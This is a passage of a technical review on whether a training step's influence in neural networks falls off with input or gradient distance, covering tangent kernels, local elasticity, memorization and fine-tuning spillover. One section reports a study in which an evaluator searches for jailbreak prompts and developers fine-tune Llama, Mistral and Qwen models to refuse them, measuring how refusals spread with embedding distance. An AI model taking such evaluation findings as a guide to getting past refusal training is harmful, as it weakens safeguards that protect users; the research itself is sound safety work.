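Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2019), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, also work out the border case, r = 1. In this case the kernel grows in proportion to depth, but three times as fast for an input paired with itself as for two different inputs. The cosine therefore approaches one third for every pair of different inputs, however similar they are. Xiao et al. compare the two phases to a Gaussian kernel whose width either doubles with each layer or shrinks towards zero.

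A model in which training on each example changes only the prediction for that example satisfies the conjecture but cannot generalize to new inputs. Xiao and colleagues trained convolutional networks, a type designed for images, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Deep in the chaotic phase, the networks fitted every training picture, but their accuracy on new pictures was around 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

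A flat kernel makes one-step influence nearly the same everywhere, but at any finite depth the kernel's values still differ slightly between pairs of inputs, and long training amplifies these differences. Xiao and colleagues find that the predictions of fully trained networks in the ordered phase still depend on the data at any depth, although the training time grows exponentially with depth. One-step influence can therefore show almost no locality even when the fully trained model distinguishes between near and far inputs.

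For classification only the sign of the output matters, and the limits are different again. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022), in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, let both width and depth go to infinity, for two classes and inputs with no negative coordinates on a sphere. The activation function determines which of three classifiers results:

- If the activation function and its slope both average zero over normally distributed inputs, the network becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier. An example is (x² − 1)/√2.
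- If the function averages zero but its slope doesn't, the network weights each training label by a kernel that behaves like 1/distanceᵅ at short distances.
- If the function doesn't average zero, as with ReLU, the network generally takes a majority vote and gives every input the more common training label.

No useful bound holds for majority vote. With 501 positive labels and 500 negative ones, changing one positive label to negative reverses the prediction for every input outside the training set. This can happen even when the kernel is a spike, because its tiny values away from the spike are all equal and still determine the sign of the prediction.

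Radhakrishnan and colleagues show that when the exponent α of a power-law kernel equals the dimension of the data, the classifier approaches the lowest possible error rate as the training set grows. With a larger α it behaves like a nearest-neighbour method, and with a smaller one like a majority vote. So in this setting an ideal classifier is local, but its kernel falls off with distance far more slowly than a Gaussian.

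The theory describes some finite-width networks better than others. *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (2020) reports experiments in which the tangent kernel barely changed during training in the ordered phase, whatever the depth. In the chaotic phase it changed substantially in deep networks, and the theory held only for networks that were shallow relative to their width. But ordered networks with 20 layers mostly failed to reach a low training loss. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the theory often fails when learning rates are large or width is limited. The depth results are therefore weak evidence about the networks used in practice.

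### Locally elastic stability

Deng and colleagues assume rather than prove that a bounding function on pairs of examples exists, and ask what follows from it. With m training examples, they assume that removing z changes the loss at z' by at most β(z, z')/m, where β does not depend on m, has an upper limit and changes only gradually as z changes. They call this reasonable because older stability bounds for several methods also shrink as 1/m.

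From this they derive a bound on overfitting, the gap between a model's average loss on new data and its average loss on the training data. Let B be the average of β(z, z') over new examples z', for the training example z with the highest such average. If the loss is always between 0 and 1, then for large enough m the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

2B/m + 2 · (2B + ε + 1) · √(2 · log(2/δ)/m)

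where ε is any positive number chosen in advance. The corresponding bound from uniform stability uses U, the largest β for any pair, in place of B:

2U/m + (4U + 1) · √(log(1/δ)/(2m))

The gain is large if a few pairs have a strong influence and most have hardly any. With U = 300, B = 2, ε = 2 and δ = 0.05, the new bound is about 39 times smaller at the same m.

However, "large enough" can mean a very large training set. One of the conditions Deng and colleagues list as sufficient is that log(C · m)/m is at most ε²/(64U²), where C depends on the dimension of the data. In this example, that takes about 25 million training examples even if C is only 1. The required number grows roughly with the square of U/ε, so the theorem requires more data when the influences are more uneven. Deng and colleagues name this as a limitation, along with the upper limit on the loss, which is typically very large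 for neural networks.

The theorem depends only on the average B, not on distance, so it would hold equally well if the strongly affected inputs were scattered at random.

The values of β that Deng and colleagues prove for specific methods do not depend on how similar the two inputs are either. For kernel models with a penalty on large weights, β is proportional to √K(x, x) · √K(x', x'), the product of a size for each input. With a Gaussian kernel both sizes are 1, so β is the same for every pair and the result reduces to uniform stability, even though the effect of a single training step with that kernel fades quickly with distance. For gradient descent, β depends on how steeply the loss at each of the two examples can change with the parameters. Where these results improve on uniform stability, they do so because some inputs are less sensitive than others. For neural networks, the evidence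 that β is small between dissimilar inputs comes from measurement.

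## Measurements that support locality in neural networks

In 2019 He and Su tested locality on artificial data whose geometry they knew. They took one gradient step on an input x, then divided the change in the prediction at another input x' by the change at x itself:

S(x', x) = |f(x', w⁺) − f(x', w)| / |f(x, w⁺) − f(x, w)|

If S is 0.2, the prediction at x' changed a fifth as much as the prediction at x. For a small step, the learning rate and the error at x cancel in the one-step formula, so S reduces to |K(x', x)| / K(x, x). S therefore measures how widely a step's effect spreads, but not how large the effect is.

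In one experiment, each of two classes formed a closed curve winding around a ring-shaped surface. He and Su trained a network with 40,960 ReLU units to tell the curves apart, then measured the correlation between S for pairs of points on the same curve and the distance between the points along the curve. The correlation was −0.97, compared with −0.48 for a network of the same size without the nonlinear activation function. When the classes formed two box-shaped walls, one inside the other, the correlations were −0.92 for a ReLU network and −0.14 for a linear one.

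### Why a step might act locally

He and Su explain the difference with a formula for a wide two-layer network with random weights. S is roughly the absolute value of

(x · x' + 1) / (|x|² + 1) × (share of the units active at x that are also active at x')

A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive. A training step on x adjusts only the units active at x, and these adjustments affect the prediction on x' only through units that are also active at x'. A linear network has no such restriction, so only the first factor applies.

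The points (8, 0, 1) and (−8, 0, 1) are on opposite sides of the ring. The first factor is −62/66, so in a linear network a training step on one point changes the prediction at the other by 94% as much as at the trained point, in the opposite direction. In a ReLU network with random weights, only about 11% of the units active at one point are active at the other, which reduces the change to about 10%.

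A ReLU network is still not local everywhere. If x has length 1 and x' is ten times x, the first factor is 5.5 and the second is 0.78, so training on x changes the prediction at x' 4.3 times as much as the prediction at x. The ring experiment could not show this because all its points lie between 7 and 9 units from the centre.

Vaintrob's *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model* gives a related informal argument. A ReLU network can build a convex function as the maximum of several linear functions, and changing one linear function alters the output only where that function is the largest. For example, in the maximum of −2x − 1, 0 and 2x − 1, raising the middle function from 0 to 0.1 changes the output only between −0.55 and 0.55. But raising the last function by 0.1 changes the output for every x above 0.45. The argument therefore has the same gap at the edge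 of the data as the nearest-neighbour method.

Vaintrob suggests that some learning is local in this way, such as learning to complete "Barack" with "Obama", while some is probably more diffuse, such as learning logic. He calls the wider model that includes this argument a "hot take" and isn't confident it is correct. The model also requires features that occupy only a few dimensions, because randomly scattered points in a space with many dimensions are all far apart, and "local" would mean little there.

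### Local elasticity in photographs

For photographs, nobody knows in advance the right way to measure distance. He and Su trained ResNet-152, a large image classifier, for one step on a picture of a tabby cat. They then measured how much its predictions on other pictures changed, using KL divergence, which compares two lists of probabilities. The change was 0.03 for a tiger cat and 0.002 for a warplane, although the warplane was closer to the tabby cat in pixel distance (511 against 854). In a test with 50 tabby cats, predictions for tiger cats also tended to change more than predictions for warplanes.

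The averages He and Su report are hard to reconcile with this. The average change relative to the tabby cat was 4.4 for the tiger cats and 6.6 for the warplanes, whereas locality predicts a larger change for the tiger cats. A few extreme ratios could explain the discrepancy, since the test used only the ranking of the changes, but He and Su do not discuss it.

Their larger experiment tested whether influence could reveal classes the network had never been told about. They gave pictures of two digits, such as 5 and 9, the same label and trained a network to separate them from other digits. They then measured how a training step on each picture changed the predictions for the rest, and used a standard clustering method on these measurements to divide the pictures into two groups. If influence is local, a step on a 5 should mostly affect predictions for other 5s.

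This worked well for some pairs. For 5 and 9, the groups matched the true digits for 89.3% of the pictures, compared with 56.3% when the same clustering method used the pixels directly and about 50% for guessing. A convolutional network with a version of the measure based on the tangent kernel reached 97.6%.

Other results were much weaker:

- On CIFAR-10, the best version of the measure for each pair of classes reached only 53.5% to 63.0%.
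- A small residual network, a type with shortcuts between layers, did poorly on most pairs of digits. He and Su conclude that it does not seem to capture local elasticity.
- For 5 and 8, accuracy was 75.9% when the other digits were 3 and 9, but 51.2% when they were 2 and 6.
- With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, accuracy on 5 and 8 was at most 52.7%, whatever the other digits were.

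Starting from random weights instead of nearly trained ones reduced the accuracy for 5 and 9 from 89.3% to 59.0%. This suggests that much of the locality comes from training, so a distance based only on the architecture would not capture that part.

### How locality changes during training

Earlier in 2019, *Stiffness*, by Fort, Nowak and colleagues, measured how locality depends on distance in input space. They define the stiffness between two labelled examples as the cosine of the angle between their loss gradients. A small training step that lowers the loss on one example also lowers the loss on the other if the stiffness is positive, and raises it if the stiffness is negative.

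Fort and colleagues scaled every image to the same length and defined the distance between two images as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from 0 to 2. For pairs of images in the same class, stiffness fell on average as distance grew. They fitted a straight line to this decline and called the distance at which the line reached zero the "dynamical critical length". They did this for fully connected and convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

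The critical length shrank during training. It was also smaller in networks trained with a higher learning rate, even at the same training loss. Two inputs the same distance apart can therefore be within the critical length in one network and beyond it in another, so a bounding function fitted to one training run may not hold for the next.

Training on one input can still substantially affect another beyond the critical length, where the average stiffness reaches zero. If half of the pairs at some distance have a cosine of 0.5 and the other half −0.5, stiffness averages zero, yet every step on one input in a pair would have a substantial effect on the other. Evidence that distance caps this effect would need at least the average of the absolute cosines, and really the largest of them. The cosine also does not account for the lengths of the gradients, and the distance experiment left out pairs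 from different classes.

Stiffness also depends on class itself. Fort and colleagues trained a network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, which belong to 20 broader groups. Stiffness was highest within a class, but it was also higher between classes in the same group than between other classes, although training didn't use the group labels. There was a weaker division between living and non-living things. After the network began to overfit, stiffness fell towards zero even within classes.

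In *Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets*, Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) tracked He and Su's ratio S while training a five-layer network to add up the absolute values of 50 numbers. For one fixed input, S tended to fall with distance at all six points they checked, from step 100 to step 2,400, so the effect was present early. But S also rose quickly while the network's error was falling fast, and then stayed high. The network was therefore most local at the start of training, and later steps changed predictions on other inputs more, relative to the change on the example itself.

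Classifiers behaved differently. Dan and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, on three classes from CIFAR-10 and three from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The original ratio did not separate pairs of images in the same class from pairs in different classes. They replaced it with a ratio of KL divergences, averaged over 20 images per class, which separated the two kinds of pairs in every case. As training went on, the new ratio stayed fairly constant within classes and fell between classes. This agrees with Fort and colleagues' finding that classifiers become more local, but the need for a new measure shows how much the result depends on what counts as a change.

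Dan and colleagues also propose a two-part hypothesis close to the conjecture. The first part is that there is a metric under which, for any example that affects x', some nearer example affects x' more. The second is that some symmetric function of the two inputs bounds S, up to a constant, at every stage of training. They do not require this function to depend on the metric. Both parts are easy to satisfy, because the nearer example can be x' itself, for which S is 1, and the symmetric function can be the largest value that S ever reaches in either direction.

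*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows that influence can also change sign during training. The researchers trained a small two-layer linear network to list the features of animals and plants. The network learned to tell animals from plants first, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. The "dog" example helped it learn about sparrows during the first stage and hindered it during the second. The example's influence on others peaked when the network began to learn a new distinction. The researchers confirmed the pattern by retraining with examples left out.

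Each object in this network has its own input unit, so every pair of objects is equally far apart in input space, and no function of input distance could reproduce the differences in how much training on one object affects another. Those differences all come from the features the network has to predict. A distance based on the trained network's representations would not reflect that "dog" affects "cat" and "penguin" about equally early in training. Any upper limit on influence that holds throughout training must be at least as high as the largest influence reached at any point during training.

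Ren's results on MNIST are more favourable to locality. The ranking of influences between digits is fairly stable, so the effects of many training steps can add up, and over a long run Ren finds clear pairings between similar digits such as 5 and 8. But Ren also reports pairings between digits that look dissimilar, such as 6 and 7.

### Which photographs matter to each other

A single training step shows how an example affects a network in one particular state. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead measured retraining influence, which they defined as how much including a given image in the training set changes the probability that the trained network classifies a test image correctly.

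Feldman and Zhang estimated the influence of each training image by comparing networks trained on it with networks trained without it. They trained 4,000 networks on random subsets containing 70% of the images in CIFAR-100, and did the same for MNIST. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they trained 2,000. They used every network in the estimate for every image, which avoided the millions of training runs needed to leave out each image in turn.

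They then looked for pairs in which a training image raised the accuracy on a test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 35 in MNIST, 1,015 in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. Most pairs were visually similar. When the increase exceeded 40 points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same series of photographs. Most of the affected test images depended on just one training image (774 of 888 in CIFAR-100).

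Removing the 964 training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs gives stronger evidence of locality. Overall test accuracy fell by 2.46 points, about as much as after removing 11,000 random images. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for about 2.37 of the 2.46 points because these images make up 8.88% of the test set. Average accuracy on the other 9,112 test images barely changed, although gains on some of them could have offset losses on others.

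*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* did not test the conjecture, however. Feldman and Zhang selected only pairs from the same class in which the training image helped the network classify the test image correctly. A picture of a wolf that makes a network misclassify a dog would not appear in their list, whether or not the two looked alike. They also judged similarity by eye, so their list has no measured distances that could be used to fit an upper limit on influence.

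When they retrained only the last layer of a network, keeping its representations fixed, they found 457 pairs, most of which had no visual similarity. They regard these estimates as much worse than those from retraining the whole network. The result still fits He and Su's comparison with linear classifiers, because the last layer alone is a linear classifier.

*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) supports the finding about near-duplicates. After four near-copies of a training record were added to the data, the five largest influences on that record came from itself and the copies. The record's influence on itself was 0.495, compared with 1.410 for a record without copies. In CIFAR-10, the most influential image for one target was also a near-duplicate, this time a naturally occurring one.

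### Refusals in language models

The most direct test on language models so far concerns refusals. *The Evaluation Game* (Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts disguised to make a model answer a harmful request, and the developer fine-tunes the model to refuse the ones the evaluator finds.

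Their theory assumes a fixed generalisation range, ε. Fine-tuning on a prompt corrects the model's output on every prompt within distance ε and on none beyond it. This is a hard cutoff like the one for nearest-neighbour models, but the theory also assumes that every prediction inside the radius changes.

In their simplest case, prompts are points on a circle of circumference 1. The evaluator moves around it in steps of 1/5, and the developer can create one new training prompt per round by shifting an old one by a multiple of 1/3. A shift of 1/3 lands 1/15 from the point two evaluator steps away. If ε is less than 1/15, these shifts are useless and the developer has to wait for all five prompts. If ε is 0.08, the developer can cover all five after three. The number of prompts an evaluator needs therefore depends heavily on whether such a range exists and how large it is.

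Wang and colleagues checked the assumption by fine-tuning three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5). They chose 47 jailbreaks from dense regions of a large public collection, covering subjects such as hacking, hate speech and drugs. They used rank-1 adapters, which leave the original weights unchanged and add a very simple correction to many of the weight matrices. Training used 1,600 examples, so each prompt appeared about 34 times.

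Wang and colleagues then tested 2,999 other jailbreaks from the collection. Of these, 2,116 were near neighbours of the prompts they had used to build the training set, 384 were random, and 499 were extra prompts at short distances. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and another language model judged whether each answer was a refusal. The researchers dropped ambiguous answers.

Wang and colleagues measured the distance from each test prompt's embedding to the nearest training prompt's embedding, then rescaled it to run from 0 to 1. They took the embeddings from each model before fine-tuning. They report three ways of turning a model's internal activity into one embedding: the last word-piece's activity in the final layer, the average over all word-pieces in that layer, and the main direction of the activity averaged over all layers.

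For each embedding, they fitted five curves to the refusal rate: a constant, a straight line, a plateau followed by a slope, two joined slopes, and a slope between two plateaus. They compared the curves using a score that rewards fit and penalises flexibility. They tested three embeddings on six fine-tuned models, three of which had slightly larger adapters, and the constant never scored best in any of the 18 combinations. With the main-direction embedding, the slope between two plateaus scored best for all six models. The table gives that curve's values for the rank-1 adapters.

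| Model | Average refusals before | Average refusals after | Near plateau | Far plateau | Slope runs from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 29.9% | 80.8% | 100% | 22% | 0.04 to 0.47 |
| Mistral | 12.1% | 85.6% | 96% | 57% | 0.14 to 0.43 |
| Qwen | 28.5% | 73.6% | 87% | 26% | 0.20 to 0.37 |

Neither a general breakdown of the models nor a tendency to refuse everything can explain these results. Scores on 200 general-knowledge questions changed by at most 2 percentage points, and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, changed by less than 5%. The models refused at most one of 30 harmless requests.

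The curves show refusal rates after fine-tuning, though, not how much fine-tuning changed them. The original models may already have refused near prompts more often than far ones. Llama probably did, because its refusal rate on far prompts levels off at 22%, below its average of 29.9% before fine-tuning. The only other explanation is that training Llama to refuse made it refuse far prompts less often.

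Differences in the original rates can't explain the whole trend, because in all three models fine-tuning raised refusal rates less on far prompts than on the average prompt. Llama's refusal rate rose by 51 points on average, but by at most 22 points on the far plateau, where it ended at 22%. By the same reasoning, the rise on the far plateau was at most 26 points for Qwen, compared with 45 on average, and at most 57 for Mistral, compared with 74.

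But the effect at long distances was sometimes large. Mistral refused 12.1% of the prompts before training and 57% of the far ones afterward. Unless it had already refused far prompts much more often than average, training on 47 prompts raised refusals by about 45 points even on the prompts least like those 47. Any cap for Mistral would have to stay above that level across the far plateau.

The strength of the trend also depends heavily on the embedding. Wang and colleagues designed the set of test prompts for seven embeddings, report three, and show the one with the strongest trend in their main figure. For Mistral with a rank-1 adapter, the evidence against a constant was 3,667 points on their scale with the main-direction embedding and only 6.7 with the average over word-pieces. These scores are probably too high, because the statistical model treats all prompts at the same distance as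 equally likely to be refused, so ten answers to one unusual prompt count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

Another limitation is that all the models trained on the same 47 prompts, which came from the densest parts of the collection. Prompts near them are therefore typical jailbreaks, and a model might learn to refuse typical jailbreaks more easily wherever its training prompts lie. Training on a second set from another region would distinguish the effect of distance from that of typicality. If distance explains the high refusal rates, they should appear near the new training prompts instead. Wang and colleagues also used only one random seed.

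The data support a decline with distance better than a fixed range. Refusals fall gradually over a band of distances that differs between the models, rather than dropping at one radius. The average increase in Mistral's refusals also grew from 2 points to 74 as the number of training examples rose from 200 to 1,600, so a value of ε measured after a short fine-tuning run could be far too small for a longer one.

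## The case that the distance that matters lies between gradients

In the refusal experiments, the evidence for a trend in the same Mistral model was overwhelming with one embedding and slight with another. This would make sense if a training step on one input changed the prediction on another only to the extent that their gradients overlapped. Distance between inputs or their embeddings would then predict influence only where it tracked that overlap.

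Charpiat and colleagues show how embeddings and gradients are related. For a network in which no two connections share a weight, they write the tangent kernel as

K(x, x') = Σᵢ λᵢ(x, x') · aᵢ(x) · aᵢ(x')

where aᵢ is the activity of unit i, and λᵢ depends on how strongly that activity affects the output at each of the two inputs. An embedding distance takes the activities from one layer and gives them all the same weight, whether or not they affect the output. In a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image, the gradient adds up contributions from all positions. An image shifted by a few pixels can therefore be far from the original in pixel distance but close to it in gradient distance.

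### A bound that follows from the one-step formula

Write g for the gradient of the output at x and g' for the gradient at x'. By the one-step formula, the size of the change at x' is about η times the size of the loss derivative times |g · g'|. The inner product g · g' is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle θ between them. If no gradient is longer than B, and the derivative of the loss never exceeds E in size, then apart from terms of order η²

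|f(x', w⁺) − f(x', w)| ≤ η · E · B² · |cos θ|

Let d(x, x') be the angle between the lines on which the two gradients lie. It ranges from 0° to 90° and its cosine is |cos θ|, so the cap is η · E · B² · cos d. The cap falls steadily to zero as d rises to 90°.

The distance d also obeys the triangle inequality. Reversing a gradient doesn't change its line, so for any three gradients g₁, g₂ and g₃, we can reverse g₁, g₃ or both if necessary to make the angles g₁–g₂ and g₂–g₃ at most 90°. These angles are then the distances d₁₂ and d₂₃. Angles between directions obey the triangle inequality, as distances on the surface of a globe do, so the angle between g₁ and g₃ is at most d₁₂ + d₂₃. The distance d₁₃ is the smaller of that angle and 180° minus it, so it is also at most d₁₂ + d₂₃.

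For one small step, the conjecture holds in any model whose gradients have limited length. For a model with many outputs, the same argument, applied to the gradients of the loss, bounds the change in the loss at x'. The proof restates the one-step formula in terms of distance and uses no facts about the task or the data, so the result holds almost by definition.

The angle between gradients avoids one problem of the shortest-path distance. In the earlier three-input example, the influences were 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, and an exponential cap had to be 25 times too high for the last pair. If the largest possible influence is 1 and all gradients have the same length, the angles are 60°, 60° and 89.4°. These satisfy the triangle inequality, and the caps they give are exact for all three pairs.

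The triangle inequality is still of little help with an untested input unless that input's gradient nearly coincides with a tested one's. Suppose the gradients of A and C are 90° apart, so a step on one input has no effect on the other. If the gradient of a new input D is 10° from A's, it is at least 80° from C's, which caps the influence between C and D at 17% of the maximum. If it is 60° from A's, the cap is 87%.

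If we used the ordinary angle instead of the angle between lines, opposite gradients would be 180° apart, the largest possible angle, even though they strongly affect each other. A decreasing φ would then have to stay at its maximum for every pair. Opposed gradients may not be rare. In *GradientSpace*, Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025) point out that texts with similar meanings can have opposing gradients, while unrelated texts can reinforce each other. They found little correlation between similarity of meaning and similarity of gradients.

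The angle also leaves out the lengths of the gradients. If lengths range from 1 to 10, the cap has to allow for two gradients of length 10, so it is 100 times too high for two gradients of length 1. Unequal lengths affect the relative measure that Charpiat and colleagues use, which is the change at x' when a step raises the output at x by 1. Suppose the gradient at x has length 1, the gradient at x' has length 10, and they are 60° apart. Raising the output at x by 1 then raises the output at x' by 5, but raising the output at x' by 1 raises the output at x by only 0.05. In the one-parameter linear model, all gradients lie on one line, so the distance between any two inputs is zero and all differences in influence come from length.

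### Early comparisons with Euclidean distance

Two older experiments compared influence with plain Euclidean closeness. The first, in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. It estimated how much each training image affected the loss on one test image, a 7, if the model were retrained without it. The size of the estimate is proportional to

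(error at x) · (error at x') · |x' · H⁻¹x|

The error is the probability the model gives to the wrong digit. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction of parameter space. In a separate check on all ten digits, estimates of this kind closely matched the effect of removing images and retraining.

Removing H and the error at the training image leaves a rescaled inner product of the two images. If all images have the same length, ranking them by inner product is the same as ranking them by Euclidean distance. This quantity matched the full estimate poorly. Pixel values are never negative, so the inner product implies that every 7 in the training set helps the model recognise the test image and every 1 hinders it, but many of the harmful images were 7s.

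The result is also a problem for the gradient view. In logistic regression, the gradient of the output (before the model converts it to a probability) is the image itself, so the inner product of two images is the tangent kernel. Plain gradient overlap is therefore correct for one training step but fails to predict the influence measured by retraining. Multiplying each gradient by H^(−1/2) before measuring angles fixes this, and the argument for the cap then works as before. But H depends on the whole training set, so this distance does too, much as how far an example's influence extends in a fitted kernel model depends on the spacing of the other examples.

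The second comparison used photographs. In *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) write a network's output for a test image as a sum over the training images. Each training image contributes a weight multiplied by the inner product of the two images' activations just before the last layer. This inner product is the tangent kernel of the last layer alone, and the weight is proportional to the derivative of the loss at the training image.

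For a CIFAR-10 test image, Euclidean distance did not indicate a training image's class, but the contributions and the influence estimates from the Hessian formula did. By both measures, dogs were helpful and horses were harmful.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Euclidean distance doesn't use the labels. The weight for a class is positive for training images with that label and negative for all others. If the activities are never negative, as is usual just before the last layer of such networks, the label alone determines whether a contribution is helpful or harmful. The comparison with digits was fairer because the inner product there included the labels' signs.

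### A lower bound on spillover

In 2026, Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, used gradient overlap to prove that fine-tuning must sometimes change predictions elsewhere. They consider a trained model with parameters w₀ and fine-tune it on m examples with new labels, which gives parameters ŵ. They then choose a population of other inputs and define spillover as half the average squared change in the model's output there:

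spillover = ½ · average of (f(x', ŵ) − f(x', w₀))²

The bound depends on a quantity called tangent-space overlap. The gradients at the m examples span a subspace of parameter space called the fine-tuning tangent space. For each unit vector v in that space, let Q(v) be the average of (∇f(x', w₀) · v)² over the chosen population, which measures how strongly moving the parameters along v changes the outputs there. The overlap γ is the square root of the smallest Q(v). If γ is large, moving the parameters along any direction in the tangent space changes the population's outputs.

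For a linear model, the proof takes three steps:

1. Gradient descent only ever adds multiples of the gradients at the fine-tuning examples. The total movement of the parameters, Δ, therefore lies in the tangent space.
2. Let r be the list of changes that the new labels require, and σ the largest change in this list that a movement of length 1 can cause. To fit the labels, Δ must have length at least |r|/σ.
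3. By the definition of γ, a movement of that length changes the population's outputs by an average squared amount of at least (γ|r|/σ)².

The spillover is therefore at least ½ · (γ|r|/σ)². With a single fine-tuning example, it equals this bound. The spillover is then half the squared correction times the average of S², where S is He and Su's ratio of the change at another input to the change at the trained one. If the correction is 4 and S is 0.1 for every input in the population, the spillover is ½ × 16 × 0.01 = 0.08.

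Awasthi and colleagues extend the bound to nonlinear models, with an unspecified constant in place of ½. The extension has several conditions:

- The loss is the squared error, and gradient descent with small steps continues until the model fits the new labels exactly.
- The gradients at the fine-tuning examples are linearly independent by a clear margin, so near-duplicates weaken the result.
- Gradients change only gradually as the parameters move, both at the fine-tuning examples and, on average, in the population.
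- The required corrections are small. The permitted size shrinks in proportion to γ, so the theorem covers only very small edits when the overlap is slight.

The proof relies on earlier results about "lazy" training, in which a model fits its data while its parameters hardly move. Researchers have mostly used these results to show that training succeeds. The proof uses them to show that the gradients stay almost the same during fine-tuning, which keeps nearly all of the parameters' movement inside the original tangent space. The parameters must also move by at least |r|/(2σ) to change the outputs on the fine-tuning examples enough. The errors from treating the model as linear grow with the square of |r|, while the change in the population's outputs grows in proportion to |r|, so the errors cannot cancel the change when the corrections are small enough.

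The conjecture needs an upper bound, but this theorem gives a lower one. It shows how high any valid cap must be for a population whose gradients overlap with those of the fine-tuning examples. For a linear model, the same algebra also gives an upper bound if the smallest Q(v) is replaced with the largest, and the largest value of σ over the tangent space with the smallest. So γ is the wrong quantity for reassuring a developer. It is zero if just one direction in the tangent space leaves the population unaffected, even though fine-tuning may move the parameters in another direction. Adding examples adds directions, so γ cannot rise, and Awasthi and colleagues note that the theorem becomes weaker as m grows.

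### Spillover that grew with distance

Awasthi and colleagues also tested whether Euclidean distance predicted spillover. Each input was a sequence of five vectors, and each vector had 80 numbers. They trained a linear model, a two-layer ReLU network and a small model with one attention layer (the component that lets language models combine information from different words). The training data were 5,000 inputs drawn equally from two populations, A and B. They then shifted the labels of 8 to 100 inputs from A, fine-tuned on those inputs, and measured the average squared change in predictions on 1,000 inputs from B. They averaged each result over 40 trials.

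In one set of experiments, the vectors in each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace of an 80-dimensional space, and the number of directions the two subspaces shared varied from none to six. With 32 fine-tuning examples, spillover rose from 0.0026 with no shared directions to 0.1555 with all six shared in the linear model, and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model. The average squared distance between an input from A and one from B stayed the same, because both populations are centred on zero and the draws are independent. A change in average Euclidean distance therefore can't have caused the 60-fold rise in the linear model or the 24-fold rise in the attention model.

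In the other set, both populations were spread evenly in all directions around zero, but the variance of B was c times that of A. The average squared distance between a vector from A and one from B is then c + 1. Awasthi and colleagues raised c from 1 to 80 (64 according to their appendix), and spillover increased as this distance grew, which is the opposite of what a distance-based account of influence predicts.

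Making B more distant in this way also makes its inputs larger. In the linear model, Q(v) is c/80 for every direction, so the same parameter movement produces c times as much spillover, which is the leverage effect of linear models again. The squares of the model's original outputs on B also grow by a factor of c, so the change is no larger relative to those outputs. The angles between inputs from A and inputs from B don't depend on c, and in the linear model those are also the angles between gradients. Gradient angle therefore does no better than Euclidean distance at predicting this increase, which comes entirely from the length of the gradients.

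If researchers first scaled all inputs to the same length, as Fort and colleagues did with photographs, c would make no difference. Euclidean distance and angle would then rank all pairs in the same order.

The subspace experiments don't rule out an input metric either. The directions two populations share depend only on the inputs, so finding them doesn't require training a model. In the linear model the gradient is the input, so gradient distance is also an input distance, the angle between the lines through the two inputs. The two sets of experiments show that when inputs can differ in length, there is no useful cap on the change in predictions that falls as Euclidean distance grows. Some other distance, fixed before training, might still work.

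An experiment to separate the two views would have to hold the inputs fixed and change only the gradients. He and Su's clustering of digits comes close, because it worked far better in a nearly trained network than in one with random weights. A distance computed from the pictures alone is the same for both networks, so it can't explain the difference.

Awasthi and colleagues tested two other possible explanations for the spillover. One was that the shifted labels on B were hard to learn, but an attention model fine-tuned on examples from both populations reached a small error. The other was that the parameters moved too far, so they added a penalty for moving away from the starting values. With 100 examples, the penalty substantially reduced the movement, but spillover remained large when the subspaces overlapped heavily. The experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's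 step, while the theorem covers plain gradient descent. Awasthi and colleagues say fine-tuning of real language models still needs a more detailed study.

### Question-answer pairs in language models

Ren and Sutherland, in work presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, extend the one-step formula to the fine-tuning of language models. A language model predicts an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each prediction depends on the question and the answer so far. The change in the log-probabilities at position m of some other answer is approximately

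−η · Σₗ Aₘ · Kₘₗ · Gₗ

The sum runs over the positions l in the answer used for training. As before, Gₗ is the gap between the model's prediction and the correct token, and Aₘ rescales the effect according to the current prediction.

K depends on the answers as well as the questions, so a gradient distance between two questions has no single value, and the inputs in the conjecture have to be question-answer pairs. The formula also shows how a cap on the change in log-probability grows as answers get longer. Gₗ has length at most √2, and so does the row of Aₘ for any one token. A training step can therefore change that token's log-probability by at most 2η times the sum over l of the sizes of Kₘₗ, where the size of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For two answers of 200 tokens each, the cap for the whole answer is a sum of 40,000 such terms.

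Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from two public collections of chatbot answers. For 500 of the training questions, they tracked the probability of several other answers every 25 updates. Rephrased versions of the correct answer and a random English sentence unrelated to the question became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. The words of the correct answer in shuffled order became less likely from the start. Correct answers to other training questions became steadily more likely, so Ren and Sutherland suggest that fine-tuning can lead a model to answer one question with material from another.

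They attribute the early rise to gradient overlap among all ordinary English text. As the model fits its examples, G shrinks and this effect fades. Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, the rising probability of the correct answer then pushes the others down. However, they infer the size of K from the kind of text, assuming it is large for ordinary sentences and small for shuffled words. The results fit the formula but don't test whether measured gradient distance predicts the changes.

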